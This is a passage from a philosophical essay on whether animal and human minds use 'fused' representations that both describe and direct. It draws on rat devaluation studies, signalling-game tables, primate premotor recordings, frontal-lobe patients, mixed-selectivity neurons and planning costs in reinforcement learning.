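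Other experiments suggest that rats are slower to take account of the new need when choosing what to do. Robinson and Berridge describe reports in which salt-deprived rats did not pursue actions that would have brought them salt until they had tasted it while deprived. The rats knew that the action produced salt but seem to have had no up-to-date value for the salt. A taste could supply that value without further practice at the action, so this isn't fusion. But the delay does mean that a need can change how attractive a cue is before it changes what the animal chooses to do.

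### Wanting without liking

In the salt experiment, the rats were drawn to the lever and then enjoyed the salt, but either response can occur without the other. Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge (2009), in *Dissecting components of reward*, distinguish the pleasure of a reward ("liking"), the pull of the reward or its cues ("wanting") and what the animal has learned about it. They put the words in quotation marks because neither has to be conscious, and because "wanting" isn't a considered desire. A man who has resolved to give up cigarettes may still feel this pull when he sees a packet.

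Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, had argued for the distinction from work on dopamine, a chemical that carries signals in the brain. Researchers had proposed that dopamine produces the pleasure of rewards or drives learning about them. Berridge and Robinson rejected both proposals after reviewing the evidence and examining how much capacity for reward remained after dopamine depletion. In their view, dopamine makes rewards attractive without making them pleasant.

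On their theory of addiction, repeated drug use makes this system more reactive, so cues for the drug produce increasingly strong cravings even if the drug gives no more pleasure than before. They suggest that people could come to want a drug they know to be unpleasant. The salt experiment supports this only indirectly, because the salt had become pleasant to the rats by the time they wanted it, even though they had never liked it before. Most had already reacted to the lever itself as if to a pleasant taste.

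Yon and colleagues say that craving and expected pleasure can separate in addiction. When they do, a description has separated from a directive, since a user can accurately expect to feel worse afterwards and still crave the drug. A user can also act on a craving in a way that responds flexibly to facts. If his dealer moves across town, he finds out the new address and goes there, which passes the fact test.

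But this example is a problem for the view that separation exists because it makes behaviour flexible. In a well-organised separated system, learning that something is unpleasant should make it less attractive, as it did for the rats with the devalued food, but the craving doesn't weaken in this way. The link between seeing the drug and being drawn to it looks a lot like a fused state, even though the person has accurate beliefs about what taking it leads to.

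### How much of life is habit

A defender of fused states can accept all these experiments and point to the overtrained rats. A habit fails the goal test because it continues when the animal no longer wants the result, and the fact test because it continues when the action no longer produces the result. If most of what people do is habit, then separate beliefs and desires might be a demanding extra that they use only occasionally.

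Psychologists have tried to measure how much of everyday behaviour is habitual, mostly by asking people. In a typical study, volunteers carry a diary or a phone that prompts them several times a day to record what they are doing. Researchers count an action as a habit if the person does it often and in the same setting, or reports doing it without much thought. By these standards much of everyday behaviour is habitual, though how much depends on which standard they use.

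The overtrained rats met a different standard from any of these. Suppose two women each put milk in their tea every morning while thinking about something else, and then both go off milk. The next day, the first leaves it out and the second adds it by mistake. Only the second had a habit in the sense that matters here, but their diary entries from the day before would have been the same. Frequency and inattention show that an action is well practised, but not whether it would survive a change of goal.

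The obvious remedy is to repeat Adams and Dickinson's rat experiments with people, but this has proved surprisingly difficult. Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported in 2018 that they had repeatedly failed to produce habits by giving people more training. Their participants kept adjusting their behaviour when the value of an outcome changed, however much they had practised.

These failures may mean that people keep facts and goals separate for longer than rats do. They may also reflect the limits of laboratory experiments. A few sessions of pressing keys give far less practice than ten years of making tea, and participants who learn that an outcome has lost its value can guess that the experimenter wants to see how they respond. The failures leave the claim that most human behaviour is habitual without its most direct kind of evidence, though they don't show that human habits are rare.

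Habits also tend to be parts of longer actions. A woman who drives to work every weekday may not choose any of the turns, but she doesn't set out on a day when her office is closed. She follows the road by habit, but whether she gets into the car depends on her plans. Sometimes she follows the habit even when it conflicts with her plans. On Saturday she leaves for the supermarket, takes her usual turn and notices ten minutes later that she is nearly at the office. She then works out how to reach the supermarket from there, by a route she has never driven.

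## Whether fused states are a distinct kind

A fused state would explain why a driver turns towards her office on a Saturday, because the state that represents the junction would also start her usual turn. But this explains something only if other states aren't fused. If every inner state both describes and directs, the claim that people still have fused states is trivially true. Artiga argues that Millikan's theory of content has this result.

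### From one salamander to every representation

Red-backed salamanders forage less when the water around them smells of predators such as garter snakes. Some inner state links the mechanism that detects the smell to the one that cuts back foraging. On Millikan's theory, this state describes a predator as nearby, because foraging less helped past salamanders only when one was nearby. If the state is fused, it also directs the salamander to forage less.

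None of this reasoning depends on salamanders being simple, and Artiga turns it into a general argument:

1. A representation is a state that passes from a producer, which makes it, to a consumer, which uses it. Both have functions that they owe to their history.
2. The representation is supposed to make the consumer produce certain effects, and in the past these effects were useful because some condition held.
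3. The representation describes that condition. This is how the theory assigns descriptive content.
4. The representation directs those effects. This is how the theory assigns directive content to fused states.
5. Therefore every representation both describes and directs.

The premises concern what a representation is, so they imply that no representation could be a pure description or a pure command. Millikan wants to allow for both, since she thinks that beliefs and desires developed out of fused states. Artiga thinks the main attraction of fused states was that they seemed able to explain where pure commands came from, and a theory that rules out pure commands can't explain their origin. He compares the theory with what he calls the Simple Account, on which the salamander's state describes a predator and directs nothing. That account doesn't explain pure commands either, but it needs only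 one kind of content instead of two. He leaves open whether philosophers should give up fused states or change the theory.

The argument would also explain why Millikan finds fused states in so many places, from hormones to human intentions. In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Mallory adds another example, the lists of numbers that language software uses to encode words. On this view, they describe the contexts where each word appears.

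An obvious reply is to restrict the fourth premise to states with one fixed response. The belief that there is an umbrella in the closet has many uses, so perhaps it directs none of them. Millikan herself wrote in 2004 that representations with no practical purpose settled in advance are not fused.

Artiga answers by imagining beavers that respond to a tail slap in different ways. Some hide, some run, some guard the burrow and some attack. All these responses are useful only if there is a predator, so the theory can still be used to identify what the slap describes. But a beaver might do anything after hearing a slap, so to identify this, the theory must specify which responses count. There must then be a definite set of effects that the slap is supposed to produce, and by the fourth premise the slap directs them.

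This last step doesn't seem right. A city map has a definite set of uses, getting people to addresses in the city, and it serves them only if the streets are as drawn. But it doesn't direct anyone to visit every address, or any particular one. Similarly, the slap may contribute to everything the beavers do without settling what any of them should do.

Artiga could still ask what the difference is. He wants a real property of the animal that explains a difference in content, not merely in complexity. That property would also have to separate fused human states from others, because Millikan counts the parent's remark about peas as fused but doesn't count every belief as fused.

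### Replies from Millikan and Bauer

Millikan has since replied that Artiga misunderstood her position and left out central features of her theory that are incompatible with his conclusion. His premises don't include her mapping rule, the systematic correspondence that prevents a beaver's slap from representing oxygen. This rule could supply the difference he asks for. Different honeybee dances correspond to different flights, so a dance can direct a flight by a rule. No such rule connects the umbrella belief with actions. A woman with that belief goes to the closet if she wants to stay dry and does nothing if she is staying at home, because what she does depends on both her belief and her goal.

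The same restriction would allow for pure commands. A desire for coffee can succeed only if coffee is available, so by Artiga's reasoning the desire also describes coffee as available. But the desire doesn't vary with the supply of coffee, just as the slap doesn't vary with the oxygen.

In 2020 the philosopher Mark Bauer replied differently, arguing that the case for fused states doesn't depend on Millikan's theory of content. He holds that we posit them to explain how organisms adjust their behaviour to changing surroundings without making inferences. If her theory can't accommodate them, he thinks, the theory is inadequate.

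Millikan points out that the chick can't detach "there is food here" from the hen's call and reason from it. Bauer also turns this point into a strict test of whether a state is fused. If the chick could detach the description, the call would have produced a description joined to a command rather than a fused state.

This test doesn't depend on functions or history, so Artiga's argument doesn't affect it. But Bauer's defence keeps the category by giving up most of the examples that made it interesting as a claim about people. He gives fused states a clear role in primitive organisms, but little or none in the signals of complex animals, the perception of affordances, or human thought and language. He also thinks that a state that plays no part in this kind of inference is at best a borderline representation.

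### When a state directs anything at all

Ward's distinction between commands and triggers bears on the same problem. A state can be a command if it can reach its outcome through different behaviours, and is only a trigger if it can't. Her reason is that when a state always produces the same movement, calling it a command explains nothing more than saying that it causes the movement. But when a state produces whatever movement the occasion requires, we need to mention the outcome to explain what the movements have in common.

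She adds that the state's contribution must be specific: small changes in the state must make small changes in the outcome. Parts of the brain that keep a person balanced help with throwing a ball, but they don't represent throwing. The alternative behaviours need never occur. A state that has always produced the same grasp still qualifies if it would produce a different one after the loss of a finger.

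Two of Ward's examples pass easily. One is a state in a monkey's premotor cortex, which helps prepare movements. This state can make the monkey grasp with different combinations of fingers, from different starting positions, and adjust for a slippery object. The other is a person's intention to get the last ingredient for dinner. She might go to a shop or a farmers' market, ask a neighbour or look in the garden, depending on the time of day and how much cash she has.

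It is less clear whether the hen's food call is directive. Ward counts the honeybee's dance as directive because bees adjust their flight to the wind to reach the place. By the same reasoning, whether the call is directive depends on what chicks do when something is in the way. If a fence with a gap at one end separates a chick from the hen, the chick might run towards the sound and keep pushing against the fence, in which case the call has only triggered running. If it instead heads for the gap, moving away from the hen at first, the call has directed it to reach her. In an open yard, the chick would behave the same way in either case.

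Someone could object that even the first chick seems to have two behaviours, since it sometimes runs left and sometimes runs right. Ward recognises the problem. A heart can beat 80 or 90 times a minute, and if those were different behaviours, the heart would represent a command to circulate the blood. She suggests counting behaviours by what matters for the explanation, or by what the consumer of the state treats as different. She admits that on the first suggestion, whether a state is a representation depends on the explanatory purpose, and that the second may just move the problem elsewhere. The fence makes the hen's case easier to judge, because running at the hen and running away from her differ by more than degree.

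The salamander's state probably doesn't direct anything. If it can reduce foraging only by damping one mechanism, it is just a trigger. Millikan's order of development would then be partly wrong, since some of the states she considers the most primitive representations would be too simple to contain a command. They might still describe something, but Ward takes no position on whether a state represents whatever it reliably responds to.

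But a state can be flexible in Ward's sense and still be fused in use. The chick that finds the gap may be able to use the call only to get to food. States that are tied to one outcome but not to one movement could fall between mere triggers and separate beliefs and desires. These are the best candidates for fused states that both describe and direct.

Some habits may belong here too. An overtrained rat keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants. If it would use its left paw when its right was blocked, its state directs it to get the lever down. Someone driving to the office out of habit on a Saturday might likewise steer around roadworks, even though she has no reason to go there.

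### Signals in a two-hollow game

Philosophers who study communication with game theory seem to hold the opposite view from Ward's. In a signalling game, a sender observes the state of the world and sends a signal to a receiver, who then acts. Following David Lewis, Simon Huttegger proposed in 2007 that a signal is a command if the receiver always responds to it the same way, and a report if the receiver responds differently in different situations. Ward lists Kevin Zollman's 2011 work among other accounts that link directive content to a tight connection with behaviour. She thinks such a connection would make the signal a trigger.

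A small game helps show where they disagree. A desert has two hollows, one to the east and one to the west. On any day one has water and the other has salt, with both arrangements equally likely. One animal has seen which is which, and can grunt or whistle. A second, thirsty animal arrives from the south and can turn right to the east hollow or left to the west. Both animals gain a point if the second finds water.

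| | Receiver turns right | Receiver turns left |
|---|---|---|
| Water in the east | 1 point each | 0 |
| Water in the west | 0 | 1 point each |

The animals would average half a point by guessing. They can gain a point every time if the sender grunts for water in the east and whistles for water in the west, and the receiver turns right at a grunt and left at a whistle. A grunt then raises both the probability that the water is in the east and the probability of a right turn from ½ to 1. In both cases the information is log₂(1 ÷ ½), or one bit, so the grunt is equally a report and a command.

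Vervet monkeys play something like this game. *Teleosemantics*, a chapter in *How Biology Shapes Philosophy*, describes how they run into trees when they hear a leopard alarm, look up when they hear an eagle alarm and look down when they hear a snake alarm. It derives each call's meaning from the response, so a call is true when the response would help the monkey survive. This ties the report to the command as closely as in the game, although a monkey that looks up must still act to avoid the eagle.

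The report and the command can differ only if something else varies. The receiver might sometimes arrive from the north, so that the east hollow is on its left. Or it might always arrive from the south but sometimes need salt instead of water, with a point for finding whichever it needs. If only the receiver knows what it needs, it has to combine that knowledge with the sender's report. If the sender knows too, it can grunt whenever what the receiver needs is in the east hollow, and the receiver only has to obey. The table gives the number of bits in a grunt when all the possibilities are equally likely and both animals play as well as they can.

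| What varies | Bits about where the water is | Bits about which way the receiver turns | Bits about which hollow it visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the location of the water | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Also where the receiver comes from | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Also what the receiver needs, known only to the receiver | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Also what the receiver needs, known to the sender | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Huttegger and Ward disagree about the receiver that may come from either side. It turns left after some grunts and right after others, so a grunt is a report by Huttegger's criterion. It can also be a command by Ward's criterion, because it brings the receiver to the east hollow whichever way the receiver has to turn. Ward points out that if her opponents linked commands to outcomes instead of movements, their view would be much like hers. She also notes that they assume a signal represents something and ask only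 what kind of content it has. The game can't establish that a signal represents anything, since blood also responds in the same way to every contraction of the heart.

If only the receiver knows what it needs, a grunt counts as a report on either view. This is a small version of the goal test, since the grunt determines neither the turn nor the hollow, and the receiver has to supply its own goal.

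If the sender knows the need, the grunt is a command and carries no information about where the water is. Artiga could still say that it describes something, because obeying works only if whatever the receiver needs is in the east, and the grunt carries one bit about that. Any useful command corresponds to some fact if the fact can be defined by the receiver's needs. But a receiver that can only obey the grunt learns nothing it could use when its needs change.

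### Partial separation

The receiver in the game can use a grunt equally well for either of its needs, but a real animal may have less freedom. In one of Artiga's examples, a rat presses a lever when a light comes on, but only if it is hungry. Millikan still counts the rat's state as fused, even though the light alone doesn't determine what the rat does. So the mapping rule can't require a fused state to determine the response by itself.

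Danón (2016), in *Pushmi-pullyu Representations and Mindreading in Chimpanzees*, sorts states by how much freedom of response they allow. A pure fused state automatically produces one response, whatever condition the animal is in. A "pushmi-possible-pullyu" state, a term Danón borrows from the philosopher Duhau, also has one response, but the animal makes it only when suitably motivated. For example, a predator may see prey but chase it only when hungry. With a "pushmi-multiple-pullyu" state, an animal can perceive several uses in the same object. Chimpanzees use leaves to soak up water, to wipe themselves and to sit on, depending on what they need. A detached state, such as an ordinary belief or desire, describes or directs, but not both.

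One could instead say that the hungry predator has a belief about the prey and a desire to eat. Danón grants that this is possible, but replies that a fused state limits the predator more than a belief would. When it sees the prey, it can chase or not chase, but can't use what it sees to do anything else.

In these terms, the desert animal was never a pure case of fusion, because it turned left at the rock only when it was thirsty. An animal with one habit for water and another for shade would be more flexible, but it would be no better at finding salt the first time it needed some.

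An animal that knows many uses for many objects may still be unable to combine uses and objects freely. Danón suggests that a chimpanzee might see that a leaf can serve as a hat and a stone as a hammer, yet be unable to think of the leaf as a hammer. Her main subject is whether chimpanzees attribute such states to one another. She calls that part of the proposal rather speculative, but the classification of the states doesn't depend on it.

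Artiga thought that if simple and sophisticated representations form a continuum, a theory that makes the simple ones fused will probably make them all fused. But fusion could lessen along the continuum. The property he asked for would then be the degree to which an animal's other needs can change what a given description leads it to do. Calling someone's grasp of a table manner fused would mean predicting which of her needs could change while she kept eating her peas with a fork.

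## What brain recordings and brain injuries show

Changing a person's needs can show how strongly her habits control her behavior, but not whether her brain uses the same cells to register a situation and to prepare a response. Testing for this overlap, called fusion in vehicle, requires evidence from the brain itself. Neuroscientists have found many cells that seem to do both jobs. But a brain that uses the same cells for both could still keep needs separate from knowledge.

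### Actions in competition

In *Cortical mechanisms of action selection*, Cisek (2007) proposed the affordance competition hypothesis. It differs from the view Clark calls isolationism, which holds that the brain finishes its model of the world before it decides what to do.

An animal has to choose an action and specify its details, such as the direction of a reach. Cisek hypothesizes that the brain does both at once, in the same regions. If a monkey sees an apple on its left and a nut on its right, its brain would start preparing a reach to each before choosing between them, and the two partly prepared reaches would compete until one is selected. The brain activity that represents the monkey's options would therefore also be a set of partial instructions for acting on them.

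The stages seem to overlap in the brain. *Limb apraxia and the "affordance competition hypothesis"* gives the example of LIP, a small part of the parietal cortex. Researchers have proposed that it controls gaze, that it represents space relative to the body, and that it represents how much an option is worth.

As *The contribution of brain sub-cortical loops* describes the hypothesis, one visual pathway helps to specify the possible actions, while another recognises objects and brings in motivation and feeling, which bias the competition between those actions. A monkey that had just eaten three apples could then favour the nut without relearning where anything was. Affordance competition therefore merges describing the options with preparing them, but it allows for separate goals, so evidence for it isn't automatically evidence against a separated system.

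### Two reaches at once

Cisek and John Kalaska reported the best-known evidence in *Neural correlates of reaching decisions in dorsal premotor cortex* (2005). The dorsal premotor cortex helps prepare movements, and many of its cells are most active before a reach in one direction. In the experiment, monkeys saw two possible targets on opposite sides. After a delay, a second cue identified the correct one, and after a further delay a signal prompted them to move.

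When the two targets appeared, 43 per cent of the task-related cells with a preferred direction responded if either target lay near that direction. Together, the cells produced two lasting signals, one for each reach. *Should I stay or should I go?* reports that once the monkeys knew the correct target, one signal grew stronger and the other faded.

Gail and Andersen tested whether such cells plan a reach or only record where the target is, though they studied a parietal region rather than the premotor cortex. Their monkeys had to reach sometimes to a remembered target and sometimes to the spot directly opposite. When a monkey reached to the opposite spot, the target and the movement lay in different directions, so the researchers could tell which of the two a cell's activity reflected. The activity reflected the target's position only weakly and briefly, so it is unlikely that these cells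 mainly stored what the monkey had seen.

In 1997, Akira Murata and colleagues described other cells, in a premotor grasping area called F5, that respond both when a monkey grasps an object and when it only looks at it. Some of them responded to objects of a particular shape. These cells are obvious candidates for action-oriented representations. But the monkey could look without grasping, so their activity can't be enough to produce the grip. Nanay could say that such a cell represents the shape a hand has to fit, and that something else starts the movement. Millikan could reply that guiding the grip is still what the cell is for. Recordings can't settle this because they only show when a cell fires, and what it is for depends on why evolution kept it.

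### One plan at a time

The evidence for two simultaneous plans has a weakness, because the earlier experiments recorded cells with single electrodes and averaged over many trials to reduce noise. Dekleva, Kording and Miller (2018), in *Single reach plans in dorsal premotor cortex during a two-target task*, explain how this can mislead. Suppose a monkey always plans a reach to the right first, and switches if the cue then points left. A cell that prefers rightward reaches will be active early in every trial, including those where the cue later points left. On average, it will look like a cell that keeps the rightward option open while the monkey also plans a leftward reach.

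Cisek and Kalaska had included a check against guessing. Dekleva and colleagues ran the same check on simulated monkeys that made only one plan at a time. It correctly ruled out two plans when the monkeys guessed at random, but wrongly indicated two plans when they strongly favoured one option.

Dekleva and colleagues then recorded from more than a hundred cells at once in each of two monkeys, which let them read the plan on single trials. They measured how closely the activity resembled preparation for each of the two reaches, and combined the results into an index from 0 (one plan) to 1 (two plans). When the monkeys had only one target, nearly all the activity scored below 0.2. In simulations of a brain with two plans, 84 per cent of the activity scored above 0.2 for one monkey and 87 per cent for the other. In the actual recordings with two targets, the figures were 6 and 3 per cent.

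The monkeys seemed to plan one reach and change it if necessary. On average, they favoured one target of a pair over the other by three to one, though their favourites varied from session to session. On trials with no cue to the correct target, the early plan usually predicted which one they chose.

This doesn't refute the earlier finding outright. Dekleva and colleagues acknowledge that their task needed no memorising and put little time pressure on the monkeys, who may have used a simpler strategy than monkeys in other laboratories. Dual plans might also appear only after long training. When people have to choose between two targets, they are slower to start a reach and better at stopping it. *Computational mechanism underlying switching of motor actions* takes this as a sign that competing actions weaken one another. But a person with one tentative plan might also start late, and a late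 start makes stopping easier.

Fused states don't require two plans. If anything, a single early plan is closer to the chick's response to the hen, because seeing the targets leads straight to preparing a reach, before the monkey has any information about which one will earn the reward. The monkeys' mistakes fit this too. They reached for the wrong target on 16 and 27 per cent of cued trials, and over 90 per cent of these errors were reaches they had planned from the start. Although the cue had identified the correct target, they had either kept their first plan or changed it and then gone back.

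But monkeys can also make a decision without preparing a particular movement. In *Macaque dorsal premotor cortex exhibits decision-related activity*, Wang, Montanède and colleagues (2019) had monkeys judge which of two colours made up more of a checkerboard, then reach to the target of that colour. The targets swapped colours at random. A monkey that saw the checkerboard before the targets could judge that it was mostly red, say, but couldn't yet know which way to reach. The premotor cells showed decision-related activity only when the monkey knew which reach went with which colour.

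So the monkey had to keep information about the checkerboard in a form that wasn't yet an instruction to move left or right. A defender of fused states could call this a conditional instruction to reach for red wherever it appears, and Ward would accept that as a directive, because different movements can fulfil it. But such an instruction lacks the direct link from seeing to moving that makes the premotor recordings striking.

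### Using whatever is there

In 1983, the French neurologist François Lhermitte described patients with frontal lobe damage who used whatever objects he put before them, even though he hadn't asked them to. A patient offered a pair of glasses would put them on, and when offered a second pair would put those on as well. Lhermitte called this utilization behaviour.

Affordance competition would lead us to expect this behavior if the frontal lobes normally help to select among competing actions. Without their influence, the sight of an object would be enough to make the patient use it in the usual way. Putting on a second pair of glasses doesn't help anyone see, so the patient, like the overtrained rat at its lever, seems to act without regard to whether the action is useful.

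Lhermitte's patients may have used the objects because they thought he wanted them to. A patient could reasonably take a doctor silently handing over an object as a request, and these patients said they had. In 1989, Tim Shallice and colleagues addressed this by leaving objects lying about while they gave a patient unrelated tests. He still picked things up and used them, which is hard to explain as an attempt to do what the doctor wanted.

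Even so, the behaviour could have two explanations. The sight of the glasses may start the movement directly, through a link that healthy people also have but usually suppress. Or the damage may leave the patient without goals of his own, so that he adopts whatever goal the object brings to mind and uses his ordinary knowledge to pursue it. Testing him with an unfamiliar gadget would help distinguish the two. If he read the label, worked out what the gadget was for and then used it, a ready-made link between sight and action couldn't have caused the behaviour.

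Psychologists have looked for the same link in healthy people. In 1998, Mike Tucker and Rob Ellis showed volunteers pictures of household objects and asked them to press a key with one hand if the object was upright and with the other if it was upside down. The position of the handle didn't affect the right answer, but people responded faster when the handle was on the same side as the hand they had to press with. Tucker and Ellis concluded that seeing an object partly prepares the hand that would pick it up.

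But a handle also makes an object stick out to one side, and people generally respond faster on the side where something catches their attention. If the effect comes from preparing to grasp, it should disappear when people answer with two fingers of the same hand. Tucker and Ellis found that it did, but Dongbin Cho and Robert Proctor reported in 2010 that it could be just as large with two fingers as with two hands. In 2014, Alfred Yu and colleagues found the effect when people imagined picking the objects up, but not when people simply judged the pictures. A 2019 meta-analysis by Shaheed Azaad and colleagues found an overall effect, though it depended on the type of experiment.

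An average effect across many experiments is compatible with both explanations, since attention to a protruding handle would also produce an effect. If the effect depends on imagining the grasp, it is also poor evidence for a state that prepares action whenever someone sees an object. The patients with frontal damage are better evidence because they actually pick objects up.

### Signals across the whole brain

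Most brain recordings come from a few regions that researchers had reason to find interesting. Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues (2025), in *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, tried to avoid this selectivity. Twelve laboratories in a collaboration called the International Brain Laboratory trained 139 mice on the same task and recorded in 279 brain areas. They collected 621,733 units of activity, of which 75,708 were clearly single cells.

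A striped patch appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse had to turn a wheel with its front paws to bring the patch to the centre. It got a drop of water for a correct response, and a burst of noise and a short wait for a wrong one. Some patches were faint, and on some trials no patch appeared, so the mouse had to guess based on which side had been more common recently. The mice were right on about 81 per cent of trials.

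In a task like this, describing and directing are easy to confuse, because a patch on the left usually leads to the same turn of the wheel. Meshulam and colleagues therefore compared trials that differed in only one respect. To find cells that responded to the patch, for instance, they compared trials where the mouse made the same choice but the patch was on different sides. The results differed greatly between variables:

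| What the activity reflected | How widespread it was |
|---|---|
| Side of the patch | 0.5% of cells, and no more than about 10% even in visual cortex |
| Direction of the coming turn | 4% of cells, in the 100 milliseconds before the wheel moved |
| Speed of the wheel | Readable from 163 of 201 regions |
| Reward or error | Readable from nearly every region |

The figure for the patch may be too low, since many of the recorded visual cells probably responded to other parts of the screen. The timing is more informative. Activity began to differ between left and right patches after about 34 milliseconds in the visual part of the thalamus and about 42 in the primary visual cortex, but these differences quickly faded. In parts of the midbrain and hindbrain, the differences appeared after 100 to 120 milliseconds and kept growing. Activity there also reflected the coming choice, although neuroscientists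 had often thought some of those regions simply controlled movement.

The brain seems to have an early stage that mostly describes, followed by regions that carry information about both what the mouse saw and what it is going to do. This is roughly what affordance competition predicts, and it counts against the idea that the brain handles facts and action in separate compartments. But activity that predicts a choice may not help to produce it. Meshulam and colleagues note that silencing regions with such signals has sometimes had little effect on behaviour.

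The reward signals require even more cautious interpretation. When the mice received water, activity in many regions rose and fell about ten times a second, in step with their licking. Much of the apparent response to reward may therefore be a response to licking. Meshulam and colleagues suggest comparing the same movements before and after an animal has drunk its fill, which would apply the logic of the devaluation experiments to recordings. In their own task, the mice always worked for water, and a patch on a given side always required the same turn. The map can show that signals for seeing, choosing and reward overlap, but not whether the mice could have used what they saw for anything else.

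### Cells that mix variables

Single cells, like brain regions, often don't divide neatly into those that describe and those that direct. In 2013, Mattia Rigotti and colleagues analysed recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember two pictures in order. Many cells responded to combinations, such as a certain picture in a certain position during a certain version of the task. The researchers called this mixed selectivity. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* describes it as a cell's capacity to encode a combination of internal and external variables, with weights that differ from one cell to the next.

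This looks like bad news for anyone who thinks that brains keep facts and goals apart. The two hollows in the desert show why it needn't be. One has water and the other has salt, and the animal needs one or the other. Suppose three cells in its brain respond as follows, in spikes per second:

| Where the water is | What the animal needs | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Where it should go |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
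| East | Water | 6 | 4 | 4 | East |
| East | Salt | 4 | 6 | 0 | West |
| West | Water | 2 | 0 | 0 | West |
| West | Salt | 0 | 2 | 0 | East |

No cell here represents just the fact or just the need. But cells 1 and 2 add up to 10 when the water is in the east and 2 when it is in the west, whatever the animal needs. Cell 1 minus cell 2 is 2 when the animal needs water and −2 when it needs salt, wherever the water is. Another part of the brain could read the fact from the sum and the need from the difference, and either could change without the other changing.

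To act, the animal has to combine the two, and cells 1 and 2 aren't enough for that. Each cell's rate averages 3 across the two situations where the animal should go east, and also 3 across the two where it should go west. Any weighted sum of their rates therefore has the same average in both cases, so no threshold can separate the east situations from the west ones. Cell 3 solves the problem because it responds to one particular combination instead of adding up separate effects. Four times cell 3's rate, plus cell 2's, minus three times cell 1's, is 2 when the animal should go east and −6 when it should go west.

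Rigotti and colleagues emphasised this second kind of mixing, which scientists call nonlinear. Cells 1 and 2 mix by simple addition, which *New insights on single-neuron selectivity* says is rare in real recordings. The example suggests that an animal that represents facts and needs separately requires some nonlinear mixing, or an equivalent step, to turn them into a choice. We should therefore expect to find cells that respond to both facts and needs whether the system is separated or fused.

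*A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* describes cells that do something similar in navigation. The animals had to combine a remembered cue with a visible one to decide whether to turn left or right, as the desert animal combines a need with a location. Cells that represented the correct combination were spread across the back of the cortex, more densely in some areas than others. A fairly small number of them was enough to show where the reward was.

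Cells may also mix variables for reasons that have nothing to do with action. *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* argues that mixed codes carry information more reliably, and points to cells in LIP that encode two independent features at once. Artificial networks mix variables too. *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation* describes a trained network in which about 21.6 per cent of the units responded to both the rule of the task and the stimulus. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* simulates networks of 1,000 units, and 99.9 per cent of the units mixed the animal's choice with the phase of the task. When mixing is this common, a cell's response to both a cup and reaching for it is weak evidence by itself of what the cell evolved to do.

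### When a population keeps things separable

Being able to read a fact from a population of cells isn't enough for separation. Imagine a different brain with four cells, one for each row of the table, each of which fires only in its own situation. An experimenter with data from all four situations could easily tell where the water was. But suppose she had data only from days when the animal needed water, and learned that the first cell fires when the water is east and the third when it is west. When the animal needs salt, both cells are silent and her method fails. A method learned the same way from cells 1 and 2 of the earlier brain would still work, because their sum means the same thing whatever the animal needs.

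Silvia Bernardi and colleagues based a test for what they call abstraction on this (presented at the *28th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* in 2019 and published in full in 2020). Monkeys learned how to respond to several pictures, and which responses would earn a reward, under two sets of rules that switched without warning. The researchers trained a simple decoder to read a variable, such as which rules applied, from brain activity in some situations, then tested it on situations they had left out. In the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex, the decoder often succeeded, and for several variables at once. The same populations of neurons also mixed the variables enough for a decoder to pick out many other combinations, so brains can keep variables separable and still combine them flexibly.

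This makes it harder to say what counts as a shared vehicle. If a vehicle is a cell, the fact and the need share vehicles, because cells 1 and 2 each carry both. If a vehicle is a pattern across cells, the sum and the difference are two vehicles in the same cells. The second description seems better when other parts of the brain can respond to one pattern and ignore the other. But a successful decoder proves only that an experimenter can tell the patterns apart, and the brain may not do so.

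Shared cells don't imply shared contents either. In the table, the sum doesn't indicate what the animal needs, and the difference doesn't indicate where the water is. On Millikan's theory, whether either of them also directs the animal would depend on what the rest of the brain does with it, which the table doesn't show.

Like the goal test, Bernardi and colleagues' test checks whether information learned in one condition carries over to another. The main difference is that the monkeys had already experienced the situations left out of the decoder's training, while the rats had never needed salt before. A brain with a separate cell for each combination of lever and need would have had no cell ready for the new combination.

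## Whether having many goals forces a separation

A brain with a separate cell for every combination of lever and need would also require many cells. Suppose an animal can face 20 situations and has 5 goals. If it stores a response for each combination in a table, it needs 20 × 5 = 100 entries. If it stores situations and goals separately, it needs 20 + 5 = 25. A sixth goal adds 20 entries to the table but only 1 to the separated system.

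Several formal results support the conclusion that having many varied goals pushes an animal or machine towards accurate information about its surroundings, though it need not store that information separately from its goals. This conclusion is weaker than the one the argument above suggests, which is that a system with enough goals will have to keep its facts apart from them.

### When the table is cheaper

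The count leaves out the planner, which a separated system needs to work out what to do. If the planner takes 50 entries, the table is smaller than the separated system with three goals (60 entries against 73) and larger with four (80 against 74). A useful description also has to include what each action leads to. With four actions, the 20 situations need 80 such entries, and the table then stays smaller until the animal has seven goals.

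Planning takes time as well. An animal that looks four steps ahead, with four actions at each step, has 4⁴ = 256 sequences to compare, whereas using a table takes one look-up. A cockroach running from a gust of air has a single goal at that moment and can't wait. Even an animal with many goals may benefit from storing the answers it uses most often, which could be why rats that have had a lot of practice pressing a lever stop taking account of what pressing it brings.

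The table can also have fewer entries than there are situations. If turning left is correct in 15 of 20 situations, the table needs only one rule and five exceptions.

Learning the entries may be a bigger problem than storing them. An animal has to learn the 20 entries for a sixth goal, usually by trying things out while it has that goal. The salt-deprived rats approached the right lever without any such practice, which an animal relying on a table could not do, however large the table.

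### Models that leave out what doesn't matter

A system can store its goals separately from its model of the world and still model only what those goals require. The formal case for this design comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. Programmers usually train such a program's model of its environment to predict what happens next, regardless of how the program will use the model. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a program with limited capacity should use it for the predictions it needs for planning.

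In this field, a policy is a rule that turns each situation into an action. A value function v gives each situation a number, such as the total reward the program expects from there on. To evaluate a policy π, a planner repeatedly updates these numbers:

T_π v(s) = E[r(s, a) + γ v(s′)]

Here a is the action the policy chooses in situation s, r(s, a) is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation, and E is an average over what might happen. The number γ, which is below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The model supplies the rewards and the probability of each s′. Given a set of policies and a set of functions, two models are value equivalent if they produce the same updates for every policy and function in those sets.

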